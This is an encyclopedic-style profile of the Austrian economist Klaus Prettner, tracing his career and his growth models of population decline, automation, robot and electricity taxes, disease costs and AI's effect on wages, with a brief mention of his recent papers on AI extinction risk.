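# Klaus Prettner: an economist's work on population, automation and the risks of advanced AI

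## Career and collaborators, from Vienna to Harvard, Göttingen, Hohenheim and WU

Klaus Prettner (born 1982) is an Austrian economist and Professor of Macroeconomics and Digitalization at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna). He studies long-run economic growth, mostly with mathematical models and often with data from many countries. He first studied whether an economy can keep growing while its population ages and shrinks. In the late 2010s he turned to how automation affects growth, wages and inequality. Since 2025 he has also co-written papers on how large a risk of human extinction from advanced AI would be worth accepting for the prosperity that AI might bring.

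Prettner kept working on his earlier questions after he took up the later ones. His *Curriculum Vitae* of April 2026 lists 80 journal articles, and the six from 2026 include one on population change, one on taxing robots and three on the economic cost of disease. He wrote only four of the 80 alone, so he shares nearly every position in this work with co-authors. In a profile for the Global Labor Organization, a network of labour economists, he lists his main interests as growth and inequality, automation, and the long-run effects of demographic change, but does not include extinction risk.

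### Some growth economics

A production function is a rule that links what an economy uses to what it produces. A common textbook form is

Y = K^α · H^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and H is human work, adjusted for how productive that work is. The adjustment is where human capital comes in, meaning the education, skill and health that make a person's work productive. A country with fewer workers can have more H than before if those workers are healthier or better schooled, and a good deal of Prettner's research on population turns on that possibility.

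The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. If firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, the owners of capital receive a fraction α of national income and workers receive the rest, called the labour share. With α at one third, workers get two thirds of income however much capital people accumulate. Robots change this result because they are capital but do the job of labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a wider function, Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), in which physical capital needs an operator and G combines instructions from people and from AI. The income shares of capital, human work and AI add up to one, and if AI can perform every essential task, the human share tends to zero.

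The discount rate is the percentage by which well-being counts for less with each year it lies in the future. Well-being 50 years from now has about 37 per cent of the weight of well-being today at a rate of 2 per cent, and about 9 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent. Extinction would eliminate all future human well-being, so the rate strongly affects any calculation of how much people should give up to avoid it.

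### Vienna and Harvard, 2006 to 2012

Prettner earned all his degrees at the University of Vienna: a master's in economics in October 2006, a second master's in statistics in July 2007 and a doctorate in economics in July 2009. His earliest work was applied and had little to do with population. On a 2007 contract for the Austrian National Bank, he assessed the effects of fully opening the Austrian labour market to citizens of eight eastern European countries that had joined the European Union. He also designed and maintained a quarterly forecasting model for the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. The first article in his CV, written with three co-authors, is a 2009 study of how the eurozone and United States economies affect each other.

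Prettner began working on demography in his first research post, as a research assistant in population economics at the Austrian Academy of Sciences from March 2008. He became a postdoctoral researcher there in October 2009. The academy's Vienna Institute of Demography published his *Population ageing and endogenous economic growth* (2009) as a working paper. He added longer lives to a model in which long-run growth comes from researchers' new ideas, and concluded that greater longevity raises growth. He won the Austrian Economic Association's Young Economist Award in 2009 and 2010, and the European Regional Science Association's Epainos Award in 2009.

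His main collaborator at this stage was Alexia Prskawetz, a population economist later elected to Academia Europaea, a European learned society, for her work in that field (IIASA, *Alexia Fürnkranz-Prskawetz elected as new member of Academia Europaea*). In *Demographic Change in Models of Endogenous Economic Growth* (2010), she and Prettner surveyed what growth theory had to offer on demographic change. They explained that in older models, population affects prosperity mainly through the number of people, the make-up of the workforce and the amount of capital per worker. Newer models also let population affect technological change itself. Prettner's habilitation, his doctorate-era working paper and most of his early articles use models of the newer kind. Prskawetz co-authored six of his 80 journal articles.

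From March 2011 to February 2012 Prettner was on leave from the academy as a postdoctoral fellow in population economics at Harvard, with a $51,200 grant from the Max Kade Foundation for work on demography and long-run growth. His longest collaboration, with the Harvard economist and demographer David Bloom, began around the same time. Bloom led a 2011 report by the World Economic Forum and the Harvard School of Public Health on what non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes cost the world economy, and Prettner was one of its many authors. Prettner's publication list includes nothing on health before that year. Bloom has since co-written 28 of the 80 articles, more than anybody else, on subjects from women's health to the future of work. Prettner also published a 2014 model of life expectancy and retirement with David Canning, another co-author from the Harvard circle.

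### Göttingen and the Vienna University of Technology, 2012 to 2015

Prettner was an assistant professor at the University of Göttingen from May 2012 to August 2014, where he continued his earlier line of research. His 2012 paper with Timo Trimborn on demographic change and research-based growth appeared in Göttingen's working-paper series and is cited in Gehringer and Prettner's *Longevity and technological change* (2019).

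The growth theorist Holger Strulik co-wrote eight of the journal articles, in a partnership that began before Göttingen. *R&D-Based Growth in the Post-Modern Era* (Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz, 2010), a first version of their model of falling fertility and rising education, circulated through the University of Hannover. The *Journal of Economic Growth* published the finished article in 2013. Prettner and Strulik later wrote about gender equity and the escape from poverty, trade and the family, and contraception and religious belief. Their last two joint articles on the list, from 2020 and 2021, are about automation and robots, the second of Prettner's large questions.

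Alongside his posts in Vienna, Harvard and Göttingen, Prettner taught mathematical economics at the Vienna University of Technology from 2010. He was a tenure-track assistant professor there from September 2014 to September 2015. In November 2014 the university awarded him his habilitation, the qualification that universities in German-speaking countries traditionally expect of a future professor. His 117-page thesis, *Analyzing the long-run growth effects of demographic change in modern knowledge-based economies* (2013), collects six publications. According to his WU staff page, he and Mikuláš Luptáčik have since written the second edition of a textbook on mathematical optimization for economists.

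### Hohenheim and the turn to automation, 2015 to 2020

In October 2015 Prettner became a professor at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart. WU Vienna's *3 new professors to strengthen WU's profile* describes his chair there as covering growth and distribution. Distribution was the newer subject for him. From January 2017 he was the speaker of a Hohenheim research network, Inequality and Economic Policy Analysis. He was also the main applicant for the €143,500 grant that funded it. In a 2016 working paper, he and Andreas Schäfer examined how the spread of higher education could first lower and later raise inequality.

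Prettner's work on automation followed soon after. He spoke about it at an Austrian science conference in October 2017, and in 2018 he published German-language surveys of its economic effects with Niels Geiger and Johannes Schwarzer. None of the first 26 of his 80 journal articles, which run to the end of 2018, has automation, robots or AI in its title. The 27th, a short theoretical note from 2019 that he wrote alone, is on automation, and so are the next two. The following table groups the articles listed in Prettner's CV by the topic of their titles, with three counted in both the population and automation columns.

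| Years | Articles | Population change | Disease and injury | Automation, robots or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015–2018 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019–2022 | 30 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 2023–2026 | 24 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Titles are a rough guide, and much of the rest concerns education, trade, institutions or measures of well-being. Still, the table shows more than a shift from population to robots, since work on disease grew as fast as work on robots. Michael Kuhn, who works on the economics of health and ageing, is the most important collaborator here after Bloom. He co-wrote 24 articles, 18 of them also with Bloom. The first with Kuhn, in 2016, modelled how health care affects growth and welfare. About ten of the 23 later ones estimate what diseases or injuries cost the economies of particular countries or of the world, most of them with Simiao Chen as first author. The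 others range from fertility and retirement to the spread of COVID-19.

Prettner and Bloom also wrote a textbook, *Automation and Its Macroeconomic Consequences*, which came out in June 2020, in Prettner's last months at Hohenheim. It covers theory, evidence and social effects, and considers policies that could offset the harm automation does to the distribution of income without discouraging firms from adopting new machines. In their 2026 survey of policies for advanced AI, Growiec and colleagues repeatedly cite the book's seventh chapter, including on basic income, land taxes and consumption taxes.

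Prettner's first paper with the macroeconomist Emanuel Gasteiger appeared the same year as a Vienna University of Technology working paper, and a journal published it in 2022. It examines what a robot tax (a tax on the use or the income of robots and similar machines) would do in an economy where robots hold down wages. Their only other joint article on the list, from 2026 with Kuhn and Matthias Mistlbacher, is about taxing the electricity that robots use.

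### WU Vienna since 2020

Prettner moved to WU in September 2020. He told the university that he planned to model how the current wave of digitalization affects long-run growth and inequality, and his work since then has largely followed that plan. He also continued to work on demography, and in 2021 and 2022 he led a project at the Austrian Academy of Sciences on the economic consequences of population decline. A €144,000 grant from the Austrian National Bank's research fund, for 2022 to 2025, paid for a study of whether jobs with a high risk of infection are also jobs that machines could take over.

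Prettner began working on AI itself with a 2023 working paper, written with Bloom, Jamel Saadaoui and Mario Veruete, on the skill premium, the extra pay that highly educated workers earn compared with others. In October 2023 he held short guest professorships in Bologna and Perugia at the invitation of Antonio Minniti and Francesco Venturini. In 2025 the three published a study of AI and the labour share in European regions.

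Prettner's CV also lists him as an organiser or programme committee member of the Conference on Robots and Automation every year from 2022 to 2025. WU hosted the fourth conference in September 2025. In his *Call for Papers*, Prettner stressed that the meeting brings economists together with the International Federation of Robotics, the main supplier of the robot data they use. This gives researchers who estimate the effect of robots on wages a useful chance to question the people who compile the data.

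His editorial work follows his interests fairly closely. He has been an associate editor of *The Journal of the Economics of Ageing* since January 2015. In his Global Labor Organization profile, Prettner also lists associate editorships at the *Journal of Population Economics* and *Macroeconomic Dynamics*, which are missing from his CV. He guest-edited special issues on ageing and inequality in 2018 and 2019 and on depopulation in 2022 and 2023. In 2026 he is guest-editing an issue of *Economic Modelling* on AI, data investment and the digital economy.

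WU gave him its award for an outstanding publication in 2023 and 2025, and in 2026 he became a member of Academia Europaea. The society has over 5,500 members and invited 275 new ones that March, according to its *Elected members 2026* (2026). Its biography of him, *Klaus Prettner* (2026), credits him with helping to make population ageing a central concern of macroeconomics. A society can be expected to describe its members generously, but his publication list supports a more modest version of the claim, since he has been putting demographic change into growth models for some 17 years.

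### Jakub Growiec and the papers on AI risk

Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, is the newest of Prettner's main collaborators and the one with whom Prettner took up extinction risk. Growiec also came from growth theory. In his slides for a February 2026 seminar, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), he sums up his old attitude to growth as "the more, the better" and says that he now also studies the danger of AI takeover and human extinction. Prettner came to the subject through his work on automation. Their first joint paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), cites Prettner's 2019 note on automation and his 2020 article with Strulik. The term p(doom) means the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In their second paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (September 2025), they argue that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient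 and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

The CV of April 2026 lists no journal article with Growiec because the collaboration is recent and perhaps also because the first paper was hard to publish. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Growiec wrote that conference and seminar audiences received the paper well but that the experience with journals was the opposite. It has since appeared in *Economic Modelling*. By September 2026 the two had also published an article in *Economics Letters* on the best way to tax AI, with Maciej Szkróbka of the same Warsaw school, and the three had finished their survey of redistributive policies. A Polish National Science Center grant supported that survey. Its title presents "Extinction or Cornucopia" as the possible outcomes of artificial general intelligence.

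## Can economies grow while populations shrink?

In a research-based growth model, long-run growth comes from new ideas, which people have to discover. A larger population discovers more ideas, and everyone benefits because, unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at the same time. This was reassuring while populations grew, but fertility has since fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman in nearly every country that does much research. Europe and Japan fell below it in the 1970s. If smaller populations produce fewer ideas, economic growth may be at risk.

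### Jones and the Empty Planet

Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford University, has put this worry in its strongest form. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts with a model in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. A constant population then gives constant growth forever. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, growth shrinks by the same percentage, and all the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount:

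long-run income ÷ today's income = e^(g/d),

where g is today's growth rate of income per person and d is the yearly rate of population decline. With both at 1 per cent, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are now and then stop getting richer, while their numbers go on falling towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

The limit is lower if ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as case studies of research productivity suggest. With the same two rates of 1 per cent, Jones calculates that income per person would rise by only 60 to 90 per cent in total. Growth is limited because, when the population declines, the number of years that all future people will spend working and thinking is finite. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, it comes to about 100 times what today's population puts in during one year. A constant population, even a small one, would still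 keep raising living standards without limit in this model, though ever more slowly.

Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have. They value children for their own sake but ignore the ideas those children may contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this with a policy such as a subsidy for having children, but only if it acts early enough. In Jones's calibration, it is too late once productivity growth has dropped to about 0.1 per cent a year. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas of one more child add almost nothing, and even the best available policy leads to the Empty Planet.

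Jones does not present this as a forecast. He notes that automation and AI might make idea production efficient enough for growth to continue with fewer people. Prettner's answer begins with education, which Jones leaves out of his main model.

### Fewer children, more schooling

In *The Past and Future of Knowledge-based Growth*, Strulik, Prettner and Prskawetz (2012) change the input to research to total human capital, H = h · L, where L is the number of workers and h is human capital per worker. A fall in L does not reduce H if h rises enough to offset it, but the formula alone does not explain why h would rise that much.

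In their explanation, parents divide their income between their own consumption, savings and their children's schooling, and each child also takes up time they could have spent earning. At low wages, parents spend nothing on schooling. Once wages pass a threshold, they start to pay for it, and from then on rising income leads them to have fewer children and spend more on each.

Suppose a parent could earn 100 by working full time, and each child takes up 8.8 per cent of that time, the figure Strulik and colleagues use. With two children, the parent spends 10 on schooling for each, or 20 in total. With one child, the parent can spend the whole 20 on that child and also earns 8.8 more in the time the second child would have taken. If a quarter of the extra earnings goes on schooling, the child gets 22.2. Schooling per child has more than doubled while the number of children has halved, so total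 human capital rises if skill increases in proportion to schooling.

Strulik and colleagues stress that the effect comes from the budget and hardly depends on the exact form of parents' preferences. They show that if two economies are otherwise identical, the one whose parents care more about schooling and less about family size has slower population growth and faster growth of ideas, even if its population is shrinking.

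The link to long-run growth is a short formula. Leaving aside duplicated research, and for small growth rates,

growth of ideas = (growth of h + growth of population) ÷ (1 − φ),

where φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much existing ideas help people to find new ones. Take φ = 0.5, a population falling by 0.5 per cent a year and human capital per person rising by 1 per cent. Total human capital then grows by 0.5 per cent a year and ideas by about 1 per cent. If human capital per person stays constant instead, the top of the fraction is −0.5 per cent. People do not forget ideas merely because there are fewer of them, so growth does not settle at a negative rate. It fades to zero, which is Jones's result again.

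Strulik and colleagues examined data from 67 countries between 1940 and 2000. Labour-force growth one percentage point higher was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 points lower, after controlling for fixed differences between countries and shocks common to all of them. For the G7 countries alone (in practice six, because German data were missing), the estimate was similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They concede that causation could run the other way, since richer and more productive societies tend to have fewer children. The longer history fits their account better than it fits the older theories. In the G7, population and productivity growth rose together until about 1920 and then diverged, while average schooling rose from 0.57 years in 1860 to 11.9 in 2000.

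They also fitted the model to an average G7 economy. It tracks schooling closely from 1960 to 2000, but it starts mass education about two generations too late, and its growth of ideas in the 20th century is roughly double measured productivity growth. Contrary to the usual worry, projected productivity grows fastest under the United Nations' low-fertility scenario, with 1.5 children per woman in the long run. It grows most slowly under the high-fertility scenario, with 2.5 children, and in one version growth nearly stops. Strulik and colleagues conclude that a slow return to replacement fertility would be better for growth than a quick one.

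### Whether human capital per person can keep rising

Jones replies to this line of argument in a footnote. Suppose people add to their human capital by spending time on education, and the amount they add depends on their existing human capital raised to some power. Human capital then levels off if the power is below one, explodes if it is above one, and grows at a steady rate only if it is exactly one. Jones considers the last a knife-edge case that seems contrary to the facts. It would mean that each generation could spend the same 16 years in education and still come out more skilled than the last by a constant percentage, forever. He says studies of individual earnings have not found the rising returns to schooling that this would require.

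Strulik and colleagues had already conceded much of the point. They assume that each generation passes on its knowledge times a multiplier greater than one. They call this assumption the crucial ingredient for perpetual growth and say that nobody can know whether this can go on forever. But they argue that it is easier to imagine than a population that grows forever on a finite planet, and they invite readers to compare the value of a medical degree today with one from a century ago. The example is weaker than it looks, since a modern doctor is more useful largely because medicine has discovered more. Jones treats those discoveries as ideas, which the formula already counts separately.

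The calibration by Strulik and colleagues is also less optimistic than their general argument. In it, years of schooling level off and human capital per person eventually grows by only 0.3 per cent a year. With 1.78 children per woman, the population shrinks by roughly 0.4 per cent a year, so total human capital falls slightly. Ideas still grow by about 0.3 per cent a year because the model assumes that researchers duplicate much of each other's work. Losing 1 per cent of researchers therefore reduces new ideas by only 0.2 per cent, whereas losing 1 per cent of skill reduces them by the full 1 per cent. With no duplication, growth in this calibration would die out as it does in Jones's model.

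It therefore matters how strongly education and health respond when fertility falls. In *Declining fertility and economic well-being*, Prettner, Bloom and Strulik (2013) built a model in which parents choose how much to invest in both. In the working-paper version, they conclude cautiously that the extra investment can make up for lower fertility "under certain circumstances".

Ten years later Prettner took part in a broader test, whose results are not very encouraging for his earlier argument. In *Does human capital compensate for population decline?*, Siskova, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) estimated the percentage change in human capital per person associated with a 1 per cent change in fertility. Full compensation requires an elasticity of −1, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in fertility comes with a 1 per cent rise in human capital per person. They used five-year averages from 1965 to 2015,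 compared each country with itself over time, and controlled for income, trade, corruption, investment and the size of the farm sector. Most estimates also controlled for migration, because educated people are more likely to leave.

| Countries | Controls for migration | Elasticity | Share of the fertility decline made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | −0.128 | about 13% |
| All | Yes | −0.124 | about 12% |
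| Shrinking populations | No | −0.082 | about 8% |
| Shrinking populations | Yes | −0.054 | about 5% |

These figures use an index based on schooling. Siskova and colleagues also built four measures that include health. With these, the elasticity was about −0.08 for all countries and mostly indistinguishable from zero for countries with shrinking populations. So compensation is weakest in the countries that need it most, although only about 20 shrinking countries had enough data to be included.

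These estimates may be too low for several reasons. They relate human capital to fertility ten years earlier, but a ten-year-old is not yet in the workforce whose skills the index measures. The measures also give a year of schooling the same value in every decade, so they cannot capture the gain in quality that Strulik and colleagues describe. And the method removes anything common to all countries in a given period, including a worldwide rise in schooling. Human capital per person may therefore keep growing for reasons unrelated to family size. But the response of human capital would have to be about eight times the main estimate to fully offset lower fertility, and these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

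Prettner's policy position fits this evidence better than the early model does, because it does not rely on families alone to solve the problem. *Fertility in High-Income Countries* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2023) starts from the concern about low fertility and population decline. In a column titled *Confronting Low Fertility Rates and Population Decline*, Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner (2024) argued that a broad set of policies can deal with the economic risks, and that these policies should encourage education and the accumulation of human capital. The website Naked Capitalism, which reposted the column, listed better health care, flexible work for older people and child care among the column's other proposals. The site also doubted that governments would follow the advice, given how they now run schools and medicine.

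Jones and Prettner disagree more about the distant future than about the next few decades. Strulik and colleagues limit their claims to roughly the period that United Nations fertility projections cover, and accept that a population cannot shrink forever without reaching physical and economic limits. Over that period, more schooling can plausibly offset some of the harm that population decline does to growth. Over several centuries, Jones's argument is stronger, unless something other than people starts producing ideas.

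### Do shrinking countries buy more robots?

A country short of workers can also use robots instead. In *Population Growth and Automation Density* (2021), Ana Lucia Abeliansky and Prettner, who are colleagues at WU, asked whether countries with slower population growth adopt robots faster. Their model has two kinds of capital: traditional machines, which need workers, and automation capital, which replaces them. Investors put money into both until the returns are equal. A robot that does a worker's job brings little return where the workforce grows quickly, because labour is cheap, but it becomes profitable where the workforce stagnates or shrinks and wages are high.

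Part of this effect arises because dividing the same stock of robots among fewer people gives more robots per head. Abeliansky and Prettner show that slower population growth also raises automation capital per person by more than it raises traditional capital per person, which this division alone would not explain. In a version of their model with high-skilled and low-skilled workers, where robots can fully replace only the low-skilled, raising population growth from 0.9 to 1 per cent a year lowered automation capital per worker one generation later from 1.496 to 1.464, or about 2 per cent.

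They tested the prediction on International Federation of Robotics data for 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, averaged over three-year periods. Their preferred simple estimate compares each country with itself over time and controls for investment. It finds that 1 per cent higher population growth is associated with about 2 per cent lower growth in robots per head. These are proportional changes in the two growth rates, not percentage points, after a transformation that handles zeros and negative values. The published version, *Automation and population growth* (2023), has the same headline figure.

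The result held up in many checks. Abeliansky and Prettner added controls for income, trade and schooling, looked at manufacturing robots separately, and dropped Germany, South Korea, Japan, China and North America, which have the most robots. But when they pooled all the data without allowing for lasting differences between countries, the estimate fell to about −0.5 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to those differences, which is reasonable, but the finding then rests on changes within countries over only five usable periods. It is also a correlation, and a government that expects labour shortages might, for instance, promote robots and restrict immigration at the same time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo provide some support in separate work, which found that countries with faster-ageing workforces added more robots.

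Abeliansky and Prettner suggest that ageing countries will be the first to adopt or invent new automation technology, and that this may help them avoid some of the economic harm from population decline. That seems fair for production, since an industrial robot can replace a missing welder. But it does not address Jones's concern about the supply of researchers, because industrial robots do not make discoveries.

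### What illness costs an economy

If fewer young people join a country's workforce, it matters more that its existing workers stay alive and well. Prettner has written studies of disease costs with Bloom, Kuhn and Simiao Chen, including global studies of 29 cancers, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, dementia and road injuries. The most recent, on diabetes, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

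Diabetes shows how illness lowers output. Some people die of it before they would have retired and others stop work early, so the economy loses workers and the skills they have built up over years. Those who stay in work may take more sick leave or get less done. All of this reduces H, the human input in the production function. Diabetes also reduces capital, K, because families and governments pay for treatment partly with money they would otherwise have invested. With capital's exponent α at one third, losing 1 per cent of H lowers output by about 0.67 per cent, and losing 1 per cent of K lowers it by about 0.33 per cent. The capital loss also builds up, because lower output this year means less to invest next year.

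This differs from adding up medical bills. Output falls because patients can do less work and because money that would have been invested goes to treatment. The spending is not in itself a loss of output, since money spent on insulin is income for whoever makes and sells it.

Any such estimate also depends on whether it includes informal care, the unpaid help that patients get from relatives and friends. When a daughter cuts her working hours to look after her father, the economy loses her labour too, although she is healthy. An estimate that excludes informal care covers only the patients' own lost work and the lost investment. Adding carers' time can make the figure much higher for a disease that people live with for decades, so diseases can be compared only if their estimates treat informal care in the same way.

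## What automation does to growth, wages and inequality

Traditional machines and automation capital, the two kinds of capital in Abeliansky and Prettner's study of robot adoption, are also central to Prettner's work on growth and wages. In *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, Prettner (2019) added automation capital to a standard growth model and concluded that an economy could then keep growing without new technology.

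### Growth without higher wages

Output in the model is

Y = K^α · (L + P)^(1−α),

where K is traditional capital, L is the number of workers and P is automation capital, counted by the number of workers it can replace. An extra robot raises output by exactly as much as an extra worker, so under competition the two earn the same:

wage = return on automation capital = (1−α) · (K/(L+P))^α

return on traditional capital = α · ((L+P)/K)^(1−α).

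The original article took the share of savings that goes into automation as given. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, called this a flaw that invalidates its main findings. People hold both kinds of capital as a store of wealth, they argued, so nobody would keep the kind that pays less. Prettner's later papers do make the two returns equal, which requires

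P = ((1−α)/α) · K − L.

Substituting this into the production function gives Y = ((1−α)/α)^(1−α) · K, so output is proportional to traditional capital. The wage is constant at α^α · (1−α)^(1−α), and the labour share is αL/K. The table below shows the results for one worker and α = 1/3.

| Traditional capital K | Automation capital P | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 2/3 |
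| 1 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.17 | 0.53 | 1/6 |

Normally, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same less than doubles output, because each machine has fewer people to run it. In this model, investors add robots to run the extra machines, so output doubles. Growth can continue as long as people save more than they need to replace worn-out capital, but workers gain nothing from this growth. Below K = 0.5, robots are not worth buying, and wages rise as people accumulate machines. Above that level, any rise in wages would make robots more profitable than traditional machines, and investors would buy robots until wages fell back.

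The model's assumption that automation replaces workers one for one is extreme. Prettner's original calculation attributed about 14 per cent of the fall in the American labour share to automation. Heer and Irmen found that, with equal returns on automation and traditional capital, the model greatly overestimates the fall of the past 50 years. It also implies that automation capital ends up worth about twice as much as traditional capital. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2023) uses American figures for 2019 that value industrial robots at $17.3 billion and traditional capital at $69 trillion. Software and other automation capital would add to the first figure, but the actual economy is clearly far from the one in the model.

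### Who saves

Growth in this model also depends on what the owners of capital do with their income. Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, put the same production function into an overlapping-generations model, in which the young save part of their wages (37.5 per cent with the values the paper uses) and the old live on their savings. Retired people own the robots and spend the income from them, so only wages fund new capital. Automation keeps the wage constant, so savings per worker are constant too, and each generation starts with the same capital per worker as the one before. Gasteiger and Prettner write that automation is "digging its own grave" in this model, where growth stops even though output is still proportional to capital.

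Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others had already used overlapping-generations models to warn that automation could reduce wages and investment. Gasteiger and Prettner trace the difference between these models and more optimistic ones to how households save. In the optimistic models, a household that never retires saves from both its wages and the income from its assets. When robots earn high returns, it has more to invest, even if its wage never rises.

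Gasteiger and Prettner report that the economy still stagnates when the young can invest inheritances as well as wages, but this result depends heavily on the return from investing in robots. With α at one third, a dollar invested in their model returns only 53 cents after a generation of about 25 years. If heirs pass on 37.5 per cent of their wages, inheritance and returns, the model's equations imply that wealth grows without limit once a dollar returns more than about $2.67 over a generation. That is roughly 4 per cent a year, which shareholders have often earned. The stagnation result is more robust in the basic model because the young there have no income except wages.

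Gasteiger and Prettner say they do not expect stagnation and do not consider the overlapping-generations model more realistic. They present it as a warning that an assumption about saving, which matters little in most growth models, can reverse the predicted effect of automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) recast the difference between the models as a question of whether automation in a given economy can finance itself. It can once savings from the income of capital and machine labour cover the investment automation needs to continue. Until then, it still relies partly on workers' savings, which it may be reducing. Real owners of capital save a good deal of their income, so permanent stagnation seems the less likely outcome, but avoiding stagnation does not in itself raise wages.

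### What a robot tax can do

In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots, and Gasteiger and Prettner tested the idea in a version of their model where robots are good but imperfect substitutes for workers. Firms pay a tax on the automation capital they use, and the government gives the revenue to people of working age. Investors then put more money into traditional machines, which make workers more productive. Wages rise, workers save more, and the next generation has more capital. But if the tax is too high, saving earns so little that people invest less and output falls.

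In the simulated economy, welfare is highest with a tax of 55 per cent on the cost of using robots. The benefit is tiny, partly because that economy has very few robots. Output per worker varies by less than 0.2 per cent across tax rates from zero to 400 per cent. Even the best rate cannot restart growth, because people still save only out of wages and the transfer. Firms could also avoid the tax by moving their robots abroad and exporting the products back. Gasteiger and Prettner therefore apply their result only to a very large area, such as the whole OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

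*Innovation, automation, and inequality* (Prettner and Strulik, 2020) models an economy in which research drives growth and people choose whether to go to college. Machines compete with low-skilled workers and make high-skilled workers more productive. As automation advances, more people get degrees, inequality of income and wealth rises, and the labour share falls. An earlier version, *The lost race against the machine*, contrasts this result with the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that faster growth reduces inequality. In the model, faster growth comes with more automation and so increases inequality.

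This makes it hard to help low-skilled workers through taxes. In a 2019 working-paper version, Prettner and Strulik found the same difficulty whether a progressive wage tax or a robot tax funded the help. A tax on high wages makes a degree less attractive, and a robot tax makes developing new machines less profitable. Gasteiger and Prettner acknowledge that this limits their own result, since a robot tax that slows innovation would leave future generations poorer.

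Some supporters of a robot tax are more concerned about public finances, because governments raise a lot of money by taxing wages. The evidence so far gives limited support to this concern. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. They found that robots reduced tax revenue until 2007 but had no effect on it afterwards.

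### Taxing electricity instead

A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot. Tax inspectors can count the machines in a factory, but algorithms are hard to measure and it is often unclear who owns them. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, therefore proposed a tax on electricity, which is much easier to administer. The tax would make all electrical equipment more expensive to run. It would discourage automation in particular only if a dollar of automation capital uses more electricity than a dollar of traditional capital, and if it uses less, the tax would push investors towards robots.

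Gasteiger and colleagues estimate 2.05 kilowatt-hours per dollar for an industrial robot and 1.54 for capital in American manufacturing, and conclude that robots probably meet the condition. But the comparison is faulty because the robot figure adds up 14 years of use, while the manufacturing figure divides a single year's energy use by the value of the capital stock. In one year, the same robot uses about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per dollar, a tenth of the manufacturing figure. The manufacturing figure is also too high for this purpose because it includes fuels as well as electricity. So it is unclear whether an electricity tax would discourage or encourage the use of industrial robots. Gasteiger and colleagues leave the question of AI to later research.

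### AI and the pay of skilled workers

Industrial robots mostly do the work of people without degrees, and several of Prettner's papers conclude that they raise the skill premium. AI can write reports and code or help to diagnose diseases, so it may have the opposite effect. Bloom and colleagues modelled this effect with a production function in which robots compete with low-skilled workers and AI competes with high-skilled ones. In their model, more AI lowers the skill premium exactly when AI can replace high-skilled workers more easily (measured by φ) than low-skilled workers can (measured by γ).

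The condition compares two effects of AI. AI competes directly with high-skilled workers, which holds down their pay. It also makes the kind of work they do more plentiful, and firms may then use that work in place of low-skilled work. If firms cannot easily substitute one for the other, high-skilled workers lose more than low-skilled workers. Bloom and colleagues set φ at one half and γ at one third for a simulation based on American data.

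| Value of AI compared with industrial robots | High-skilled wage as a multiple of low-skilled wage |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.00 |
| Half | 1.70 |
| Equal | 1.62 |
| Twice | 1.52 |

Their equations imply that, between the first row and the last, high-skilled wages fall by about 15 per cent and low-skilled wages rise by about 12 per cent. The direction is more believable than the size, because twice the value of the robots is only about $35 billion, and with about $1 trillion of AI and no other changes, the formula would eliminate the skill premium. Bloom and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration and warn that the effect is small if φ and γ are close in value, and that more robots would offset part of it. They also call for better estimates of both parameters, because φ in particular is an assumption.

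### When the labour share falls

In *Unslicing the pie*, a study of European regions published in the *European Economic Review* in 2025, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2024) give some evidence that AI affects skilled workers more. They found that the labour share falls by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent each time a region's AI innovation doubles. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, one doubling would leave them with 59.0 to 59.7 per cent. According to BlueSky Education's press release on the study, *AI benefits capital owners more than workers*, high-skilled workers bear most of the effect through lower pay and fewer jobs. Prettner adds there that low-skilled workers may gain some employment, though at lower wages.

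The observed growth in AI innovation explains only a small fall in the labour share, at most 0.31 percentage points since 2000. Most of that period came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the estimate is a weak guide to the effect of today's AI. The estimate also reflects AI innovation rather than use, and a region may develop AI that firms elsewhere adopt, or adopt a great deal of AI without developing any.

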